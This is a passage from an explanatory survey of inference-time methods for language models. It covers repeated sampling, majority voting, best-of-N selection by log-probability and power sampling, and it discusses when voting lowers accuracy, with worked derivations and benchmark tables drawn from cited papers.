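Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues checked for this on GSM8K by reading 105 solutions in which the 8-billion-parameter model had reached the listed answer. More than 90% used valid reasoning, including 11 of the 15 from problems the model solved at most 10% of the time. This suggests that most of that model's correct answers on GSM8K weren't lucky guesses, but the same may not be true of Pythia on MATH.

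The same check exposed an error in the answer key. In a problem about bets on horse races, the key multiplies 1.5 by 10 instead of 11, and so gives an average loss of $3 instead of $3.50. The 70-billion-parameter model never produced the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so its coverage is one problem short of 100%, though the smaller model did produce it and got credit.

### Code, where tests can choose

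With a checker, higher coverage means more problems solved. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source projects. A code change counts as a fix if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an instruction-tuned code model, fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

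Several attempts with a cheap model could also beat a single attempt with an expensive one. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue fixed 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39, and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51.

These tests are imperfect. For 11.3% of the issues, the same code could pass on one run and fail on the next, so Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times and took a majority vote. In CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had correct reference solutions that failed the tests. The 56% figure also depends on using the same tests to choose a solution and to grade it, so a faulty fix that passed them would count as a success.

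### Varied samples help a checker more than a vote

If one correct sample is enough, it helps to make the attempts as different as possible without making them worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a version of this for best-of-N with a checker. Their theorem assumes that changing the prompt changes the model's chance of success on a given question, and that no single prompt is much worse overall than the original. Then drawing each attempt with a different prompt lowers the bound on the failure rate for a given N, without increasing the number of questions that stay unsolved however many samples are drawn.

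Mixing prompts can solve questions that one prompt alone would miss, but it can also ruin a majority vote. For example, if prompt A never solves the first of two questions and solves the second half the time, and prompt B does the reverse, ten samples with prompt A will all fail on the first question. Five samples with each prompt give every question five attempts at even odds, so the chance of getting no correct answer to a given question is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. However, on average only a quarter of the ten samples for each question are correct, so a wrong answer can win the vote if enough of the other samples agree on it.

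Suppose the answer is chosen by majority vote, a prompt that never solves a question always gives the same wrong answer to it, and all other errors are scattered across different answers. With prompt A alone, a large vote gets the second question right. With the mixture, the right answer to each question gets 25% of the votes and the repeated wrong answer gets 50%, so the vote gets both questions wrong. If that 50% were also scattered, the vote would get both right. Mixing prompts therefore helps a vote only when it spreads out the wrong answers more than it reduces the right answer's share.

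On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, Wang, Chen and colleagues drew 100 solutions per task from GPT-4o-mini, an instruction-tuned model. Adding varied advice on how to approach the problem raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%. Adding grammatical nonsense lowered it to 81.6%, so the variation had to be relevant. They found no such benefit for majority voting, either in theory or in their tests.

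Bay and Yearick expect variety to help voting more. They predict that vote accuracy will level off at a higher value when sampling settings spread a model's answers more widely, but they had not yet run the experiment. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives mixed evidence. It adds a penalty that pushes samples apart in diffusion models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage. With the penalty, voting over five samples was 76.9% accurate, slightly better than voting over ten ordinary samples. But from 10 to 32 samples, vote accuracy stayed at about 79%, while coverage rose from 93.3% to 96.3%. Pushing samples apart seems to let a vote reach a given accuracy with fewer samples, but not to stop accuracy from leveling off.

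### Voting with unlimited samples

By 2025 the models in such experiments were no longer close to pure imitators. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, tested 11 open models of at most 32 billion parameters, all further trained to follow instructions or to reason. Despite the title, they used majority voting, and "best-of-∞" is the accuracy of the vote as the number of samples grows without limit. They estimated it from at least 80 answers per problem. The table shows results for four of the models on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and on AIME 2025, 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students.

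| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, unlimited votes | MATH500, one sample | MATH500, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% | 76.7% | 94.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Majority voting can succeed even when most attempts fail, provided the correct answer is the most common one. GPT-OSS-20B solved problem 13 of AIME 2025 in only 17 of 85 attempts, yet the vote was correct, so no wrong answer can have appeared more than 17 times. It solved problem 30 in 14 attempts, but the wrong answer 188 was more common. On problem 15, it never produced the correct answer, 735, and its most common answer was 147. Phi-4-reasoning, a model from a different company, also answered 147 most often and never produced 735 in 160 attempts.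 A checker could not have helped either model on problem 15 because it would have had no correct answer to select.

Some of the lost votes look easier to fix. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but Phi-4-reasoning's most common answers to problems 13 and 22 were 487/3 and 60671. Discarding impossible answers before the count would have removed both. The correct answer to problem 22 might well have won then, since 45 of the 160 attempts gave it.

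Combining models can help if they fail on different problems. Phi-4-reasoning's vote was right on problem 30, and a mixture with 70% of the votes from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi reached 93.3%, one problem more than GPT-OSS-20B alone. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that combining PaLM with the weaker LaMDA cut accuracy on GSM8K from PaLM's 56.5% to 36.9%. But each model had only one vote, and breaking ties between two voters at random can be expected to do no better than the average of their accuracies, here 36.8%, so the result is weak evidence about larger mixtures. Choosing the weights in advance is not reliable. When Komiyama and colleagues set them on the 2024 competition and tested them on the 2025 one, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

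Few methods have beaten majority voting when no checker is available. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that voting outperformed both best-of-N with a learned scorer and several methods in which models revise or combine their answers. Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five GPT-OSS-20B samples on AIME 2024. Accuracy was 88.1% with voting, 85.4% with learned scorers, 79.2% with a random pick, and 91.3% with a perfect choice. For Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, the scorers did slightly better than voting, but the difference was within the margin of error.

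### Stopping early, and easy benchmarks

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy questions. A cautious remedy is to stop when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner, as *EMS* (2026) does for panels of AI agents. With 40 planned votes, 21 for one answer are enough to stop. Stopping this way never changes the result, but it always takes more than half of the planned votes to guarantee that the leader beats a single rival.

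Komiyama and colleagues accept a small risk of error to save more samples. After each sample, their rule uses the counts so far to estimate how likely it is that the current leader is the modal answer, with some allowance for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the budget runs out, so it can stop after three matching answers but keeps sampling when the vote is split. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, the rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples using three on average, and that of a fixed hundred using about ten.

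A perfect checker reduces the number of samples further, because sampling can stop at the first correct answer. With at most five attempts per problem on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B would need about 1.6 attempts on average and solve at least 90% of the problems, as many as it solves by majority voting with unlimited votes.

Voting has little room to improve results on the older benchmarks. Komiyama and colleagues left out GSM8K because it was too easy for their models. On MATH500, Qwen3-30B gained only 0.6 points from unlimited voting, or three problems in 500. Some of the remaining errors may not be mathematical, since the answers come in many formats and the program that parsed them sometimes failed.

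GSM8K is still difficult for models small enough to run on a personal device. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, taking majority votes over five sampled answers. They compared voting on every question with an ideal rule that uses the correct answers to decide whether to vote on each question. The ideal rule was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate and used 23–30% of the computation. Its gain in accuracy can only have come from questions where a single answer was right and the vote was wrong.

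## Picking the output the model itself finds most likely

A vote can only count answers that match one another, and best-of-N selection needs a score. When there is no checker or learned scorer, the model's own probabilities can serve as the score. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole text. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

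log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question and y_t is the t-th token of the output y. Best-of-N with this score returns the most probable of the N outputs.

### The likeliest text and the likeliest answer

A vote adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same answer, whereas scoring by probability compares those texts individually. Suppose a model can respond to a question in 424 ways. Three responses, with probability 0.12 each, reach the right answer. One response, with probability 0.22, reaches a wrong answer. The other 420 have probability 0.001 each, and each reaches a different wrong answer.

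The right answer has a total probability of 0.36, and the next most likely answer has 0.22, so majority voting over many samples picks the right one. But the most likely single text ends in the wrong answer, and best-of-N returns that text whenever it is among the samples, which happens about 92% of the time with ten samples.

Best-of-N gets this question right only if the samples include at least one right solution and not the popular wrong one, which has probability 0.78^N − 0.42^N. This probability is 0.36 for one sample, 0.43 for two, 0.28 for five and 0.08 for ten. A second sample helps because any right solution outranks the scattered errors, but further samples lower accuracy because the popular wrong solution becomes more likely to appear.

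Real solutions are much longer, and each has a tiny probability. If each token in a 600-token solution has probability 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 4 × 10^−28. No practical number of samples will include the most likely possible text, so best-of-N picks the most likely of the samples drawn. The score also favours short outputs, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1.

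### Best-of-N as sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards outputs with a higher "self-reward", a score that depends only on the model. Their main example of a self-reward is log-probability. Majority voting also fits the definition if an output's self-reward is the total probability of all outputs with the same answer.

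The idea relies on the fact that calculating a given text's probability is easy, while finding the most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is known. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, but Huang and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever one text has more than half of the total probability. Each of that text's tokens must then also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks every one of them.

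The experiments used best-of-N with up to 50 samples on seven instruction-tuned models and six sets of questions, covering mathematics, logic and college science. Selecting by log-probability beat a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved, but some combinations got worse. Greedy decoding is harder to beat because it already favours likely text.

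Accuracy usually stopped rising at around 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases it fell as N grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the drops. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were too weak on a task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems, choosing the output with the highest log-probability favored short answers that skipped the reasoning. Majority voting and dividing the log-probability by the output's length both generally gave larger gains.

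A model can also learn to produce the selected outputs directly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on the most likely of 50 samples for each MATH problem. A single sample from the fine-tuned model was about 19% more accurate, in relative terms, than greedy decoding from the original. On grade-school problems the gain was only 2%. Both figures are for the best version saved during training.

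### Raising whole texts to a power

Selecting the likeliest text is the extreme case of a more gradual method. The power distribution raises the probability of every complete output to an exponent α and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, with the sum over all possible outputs y′.

At α = 1 this is the original model. As α grows, probability concentrates on the most likely text. If one output is twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as probable at α = 4.

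Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the result differs from the power distribution. Suppose a model has three possible outputs. One begins with token A and has probability 0.40, and the other two begin with token B and have probability 0.30 each. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the A output a probability of 0.61. At the matching temperature of 0.25, the model samples the first token after sharpening the probabilities of 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, so it picks B 84% of the time. The most likely output then becomes the least likely of the three. ChessFormer had the same mismatch because it writes chess moves one character at a time.

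Whether this favours good reasoning depends on how a step's probability divides among its continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for 2 + 2 can either plan a calculation or guess. Guessing is the more likely first step, but its probability then splits between answers, with 4 getting only 55%. Low temperature makes the guess even more likely, while the power distribution favours the plan. If the model could write up the plan in many equally good ways, the plan's probability would split too, and the power distribution could favour the guess.

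Nobody can draw from the power distribution directly, because the sum in its formula runs over every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistical physics that needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
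3. Compare the new version y′ with the current version y, and accept it with probability min(1, [p(y′)^α q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α q(y′ | y)]), where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y.
4. Repeat the rewriting ten times, then add another block.

The unknown sum cancels in step 3. With solutions of average length, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

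Karan and Du compared this with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on the MATH training problems. They tested both methods on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that the reinforcement learning had not trained on. The two Qwen models were only pretrained, though their pretraining data included some text written by other models. Phi-3.5-mini is instruction-tuned. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved with one final output.

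| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling, α = 4 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
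| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling closed about 86% of the gap between ordinary sampling and reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone closed 54% of the gap for one and 67% for the other. Power sampling's largest apparent gain over reinforcement learning, nearly 60 points for Phi on HumanEval, is weak evidence for the method because reinforcement learning had made that model worse.

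Given several attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems at least once than the version trained with reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, it solved as many as ordinary sampling from the base model, so it had not lost the rarer correct solutions.

### How much the sampler itself contributes

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers never get close to the power distribution and work by keeping likely text. They examined a faster method, Power-SMC, which extends many partial solutions in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the largest weights. In a run with 64 partial solutions, about eight carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 came from six distinct beginnings.

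Talwar and colleagues then replaced the statistical procedure with a simple rule in which the model writes 16 solutions at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, continues only from copies of the four most likely. On MATH500, this rule scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

In a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) found more value in a better sampler. A rewrite from a random position mostly changes details, because the choice of method usually comes early in a solution. Their version tends to rewrite from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. When rewrites started from the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps.

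The three groups all tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, with the following percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Karan and Du | Talwar and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 62.8 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | – | 62.6 | – |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability per token | – | 67.2 | – |
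| Power sampling, random rewrites | 70.6 | – | 67.4 |
| Power-SMC | – | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Power sampling, rewrites at uncertain points | – | – | 71.9 |

Scores for ordinary sampling differ by 14 points between the groups, while low-temperature scores agree to within one point. Gains measured against ordinary sampling therefore depend heavily on the test set-up, and low temperature is the safer baseline. The samplers add between 5 and 10 points over that baseline. Best-of-N adds 4 points when it ranks outputs by average probability per token and nothing when it uses total probability, which is consistent with the bias towards short outputs.

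Zhou and colleagues also gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler. Their sampler still did better in all six comparisons against best-of-N at ordinary temperature and in five of six at low temperature. Careful search seems to improve on simple selection, but by less than the first comparisons with ordinary sampling suggested.

### When the likeliest text is a bad one

A sampler that stops short of the model's likeliest outputs may do better than one that reaches them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares reinforcement learning that rewards log-probability, which pushes models towards the likeliest text, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3% accuracy on MATH500. Rewarding log-probability raised this to 63.5% at the best point in training, but it had fallen to 19.6% by the end.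 Rewarding correct answers gave a stable 66.9%.

The training was succeeding at its own objective. In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the probability reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the outputs got shorter. When Mittal and colleagues scored every output at a fixed length, which removed the advantage of stopping early, the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%. Talwar and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to match the power distribution directly. The base model collapsed into very short outputs, but the instruction-tuned version did not, and it reached 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% when sampling at low temperature.

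Mittal and colleagues found that on harder problems, from recent AIME and HMMT competitions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less accurate with power sampling than with ordinary sampling. Beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial texts at once, also did worse. Both methods had improved the 3-billion-parameter models on easier mathematics.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show exactly when a larger exponent helps. Let P(α) be the probability that an output drawn from the power distribution is correct. The odds of a correct output are Σ p^α over the correct texts divided by Σ p^α over the wrong ones. Differentiating the logarithm of these odds gives

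dP/dα = P(1 − P)(μ_correct − μ_wrong)

where μ_correct and μ_wrong are the average log-probabilities of correct and wrong outputs at the current α. Raising α helps a question if its correct outputs are on average the more probable ones, and hurts if they are less probable. At very large α, only the likeliest correct text and the likeliest wrong text matter.

Sharpening can help at first and then hurt. In the example with 424 solutions, each scattered error is so improbable that a little sharpening helps by making these errors rarer. Once they are rare, further sharpening mostly shifts probability from the three correct solutions to the popular wrong one.

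| Exponent α | Right answer | Popular wrong answer | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

No single exponent suits every question. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 problems from MATH500 and found that using α = 4 throughout scored an average of 17 percentage points lower than using the best value for each problem. Some of that gap is probably luck, because they picked the best values from the same noisy results.

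### More correct outputs, worse votes

At α = 2 in the table, a random output is more likely to be correct than at α = 1, but a large vote returns the wrong answer. The scattered errors have lost nearly all their probability. Some of it went to the correct answer, which helps a single sample, but most went to the popular wrong solution, which is now more probable than the correct one.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in real models. They drew eight solutions per problem from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, at least one of them trained for reasoning. They weighted each vote by p^(α−1) to estimate what new samples from the power distribution would give. In one representative setting, α = 4 raised the average probability of a correct output from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered the right answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer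 from 0.132 to −0.072.

The weighted vote did worse than a plain vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst case was Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% that the same model scored with a single sample. With only eight samples, these weights can turn a vote into something close to best-of-N. At α = 4, if the log-probabilities of two solutions differ by 2, the more likely one gets about 400 times the weight. On programming tasks, two models gained 1 to 2 points and the third lost about 2.

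Yang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by ranking the eight solutions by probability and capping the advantage of the top ones. The new weights beat the plain vote in five of the nine combinations and never fell more than about one point below it.

Sharpening before a vote can also help. When Mittal and colleagues ran power sampling on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, voting over 16 outputs solved 71.1% of MATH500, compared with 66.3% for 16 ordinary samples. The outputs were newly sampled, and the problems were easier ones, where the likely output is more often correct.

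Another remedy is to sharpen the probabilities of answers instead of texts. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) adds up the probability of each answer over all the reasoning that leads to it, then raises that total to the power α. In the example with 424 solutions, α = 4 gives the right answer a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.21. As α grows without limit, the method returns the most probable answer, just as a majority vote over unlimited samples does.

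The method samples several chains of reasoning and then writes one answer, choosing tokens that are likely after many of those chains. It doesn't need to match finished answers, so it also works for programs. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a model trained to reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (programs) | LiveCodeBench (harder programs) |
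|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Power sampling | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Vote over 32 samples | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Sharpened answers, 32 chains | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |

The vote did best on mathematics, where different solutions end in the same number, and had less of an advantage on programs, where correct solutions rarely match. Part of its lead on MATH-500 may come from a limit of 8,192 tokens per output. Ordinary sampling solved only 29.2% of the problems under a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the limit was evidently cutting off many solutions, and unfinished solutions can be left out of a vote. Arzhantsev and colleagues also give a lower score for power sampling on MATH-500, 64.8%, in their full results.

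### How much good reasoning the base model already favours

On MATH500, sampling a 7-billion-parameter base model at low temperature with some search gives much of the improvement that reinforcement learning would. This works because the Qwen models already gave relatively high probability to many correct solutions. These solutions are more probable than typical samples but less probable than degenerate short texts. When training pushed models hard towards their single most probable text (the mode), they produced short and often wrong outputs. A limited search happens to stop at the good solutions before it reaches the degenerate texts.

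Much less of this hidden ability shows up on difficult problems. On the 2026 AIME competition, the best sampler that Zhou and colleagues tested raised Qwen2.5-7B from 2.0% to 9.4%, and none of their five models scored above 13.1%. Mittal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers improved results on hard competition problems where power sampling made them worse, and that it also raised coverage. For their 4-billion-parameter model, at least, reinforcement learning did more than raise the probability of outputs the model already found most likely.

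It is unclear how far these results apply to a pure imitator of people. The two Qwen2.5 base models were trained partly on mathematics written by other models, which may have made clean, correct solutions more probable than training on human writing alone would have. The power-sampling experiments also cover only models up to about 9 billion parameters, and they do not separate the remaining errors into individual slips and mistakes that many people share.

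## Hard science questions

Majority voting works well on school arithmetic because a capable model's most common answer is usually right. On graduate-level science questions, many models give one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, so adding votes lowers accuracy. On most exams, voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the average score can rise with the first few votes and fall with later ones.

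### Early gains and late losses

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* with a simplified exam in which every question has two possible answers. A fraction α of the questions are easy, meaning each sample is correct with probability p1, above one half. The rest are hard, and each sample is correct with probability p2, below one half. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 1 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones, so overall accuracy approaches α.

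To find where the average turns, compare K votes with K + 2, where K is odd and M = (K + 1)/2 is the number of votes needed to win. Two extra votes change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote, M to M − 1, and both new votes go to the other answer. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chances of a change in either direction are:

P(the right answer overtakes) = C(K, M) p^(M−1) (1 − p)^M × p²

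P(the wrong answer overtakes) = C(K, M) p^M (1 − p)^(M−1) × (1 − p)²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in accuracy:

C(K, M) [p(1 − p)]^M (2p − 1)

This is positive on easy questions and negative on hard ones. The average over the exam therefore rises from K to K + 2 votes when

α(2p1 − 1)[p1(1 − p1)]^M > (1 − α)(1 − 2p2)[p2(1 − p2)]^M

Each further pair of votes multiplies the left side by p1(1 − p1) and the right side by p2(1 − p2). The product p(1 − p) gets smaller as p moves away from one half. If p1 is farther from one half than p2 is, which is the same as p1 + p2 > 1, the gains die out faster than the losses and the average must eventually fall. It rises first if the inequality holds at M = 1, and otherwise it falls from the start. Setting the two sides equal gives the turning point:

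M* = ln[α(2p1 − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p2))] / ln[p2(1 − p2) / (p1(1 − p1))]

The best number of votes is the odd number nearest to 2M*. (An early version of the paper prints the condition on α the wrong way round, but its formula for the best number of votes agrees with this one.)

Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Then M* is 2.62 and 2M* is 5.2, so five votes are best.

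| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.608 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

After five votes, accuracy on the easy questions can rise almost no further, but accuracy on the hard ones can still fall by 0.317. A very large vote is therefore seven points less accurate than a single sample.

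Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as votes are added. If each sample has an 85% chance of being correct on 40% of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, a few votes are enough to bring accuracy on the harder questions close to zero. Overall accuracy is 0.40 with one vote, drops to about 0.39 with three, and then climbs back towards 0.40.

When a question has more than two options, the right answer can win the vote even if most samples are wrong. On real exams, an easy question is therefore one whose most common sampled answer is right.

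### The curves for GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an assistant model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They began with three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. As they added votes, accuracy peaked and then declined on college mathematics and business ethics, but kept rising on college chemistry.

They also split each subject into easy and hard questions, according to whether a vote over 1,000 samples was right. In all three subjects, accuracy rose with more votes on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. Sorting questions by the result of such a large vote guarantees that large votes will do well on the easy group and badly on the hard one, so the share of hard questions is more informative than this pattern. In mathematics, that share was 58%.

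Later experiments used four other sets of questions: 151 high-school physics questions from MMLU, 500 claims to fact-check from AVERITEC, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists who made the wrong options plausible. Chen and colleagues collected 400 answers to each question, then simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from those answers and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

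In conference slides about the work, Chen and colleagues present all four datasets as cases where accuracy rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They classed 47% of the physics questions as hard. They plot the TruthfulQA curve but don't state how much accuracy changed. They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes samples very similar, so voting changes the answer less often. These curves may therefore understate the effect at ordinary temperatures.

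### Most questions lose but the average rises

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions that voting harms. Two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every GPQA Diamond question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. A question counted as harmed if a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample.

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them publicly before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting would worsen results on at least a third of the questions for each model. This held easily, though the held-out set mistakenly included three of the 50 questions originally set aside for exploration.

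| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions harmed, held-out 151 | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| Questions harmed, all 198 | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of one sample, all 198 | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy of 64 votes, all 198 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Accuracy of one sample, held-out 151 | 0.318 | 0.252 |
| Accuracy of 64 votes, held-out 151 | 0.318 | 0.305 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy on the full set. Both can be true because the count of harmed questions ignores how much accuracy each one lost. If the right answer makes up 10% of the samples and loses the vote, accuracy on that question falls from 10% to zero, but the question counts the same as one that falls from 45% to zero.

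In practice, almost every question with a wrong modal answer counts as harmed. With an accuracy of 0.313, Llama's vote was right on 62 questions and wrong on 136. Bahuguna counted 130 of the wrong ones as harmed. The other six were not counted because Llama never gave the right answer to them, so voting could not lower its accuracy.

Gains can also be larger than losses. A right answer that loses the vote had at most half of the samples, so accuracy on a question can fall by at most 50 percentage points. With four options, a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, which raises accuracy on that question by almost 75 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

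Suppose a model taking a ten-question exam answers six questions correctly 20% of the time and the other four 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 36%. If a large vote gets the six wrong and the four right, it lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average to 40%.

Voting therefore improved the total score slightly or left it about the same. The harm rates are better read as a measure of how often the models' most common answer was wrong, which happened on more than 60% of questions. The Llama results are weaker evidence because its single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. For both models, the harm rate was highest in chemistry (67% and 69%) and lowest in biology (37% and 42%), though biology had only 19 questions.

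Accuracy did not rise and then fall with more votes, as Chen and colleagues described, even though GPQA Diamond had the required mix of easy and hard questions. Qwen, for example, was almost always right or almost always wrong on 45 questions, and there would have been close to none if all the questions had been equally difficult. Its average on the held-out questions still stayed within about half a point from one vote to 64. A mix of easy and hard questions makes a peak possible, but whether one appears depends on the number of each and how far their probabilities are from the tipping point.

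### Trying to predict where a vote will hurt

Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would raise accuracy considerably. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, and accuracy rose to 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. Some of this gain comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. Allowing for that, Bahuguna estimates that a perfect choice would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. Bahuguna then examined three signals that need no answer key.

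The agreement rule takes eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it takes a full vote over 64 samples. Accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost the same as with a full vote on every question, and the rule used 63% and 71% of the samples, respectively. Changing the number of initial samples and the required level of agreement made no meaningful difference.

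The rule is unlikely to improve accuracy much. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually pick the same answer, so the rule mostly saves samples. Agreement could improve accuracy only if it distinguished correct winning answers from incorrect ones, and it did this poorly. The table groups the questions by the winning answer's share of all samples.

| Winner's share of the samples | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: winner correct |
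|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50–75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75–100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. Llama's accuracy did not rise with agreement, though the last figure is based on only ten correct answers. Bahuguna cannot explain why agreement predicts correctness so poorly here and calls this the largest open question in the paper.

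Bahuguna averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities over each solution and skipped the full vote when the average was low, meaning that one token usually had nearly all the probability. On the held-out questions, this rule scored 0.318 with Qwen and 0.305 with Llama, the same as voting every time.

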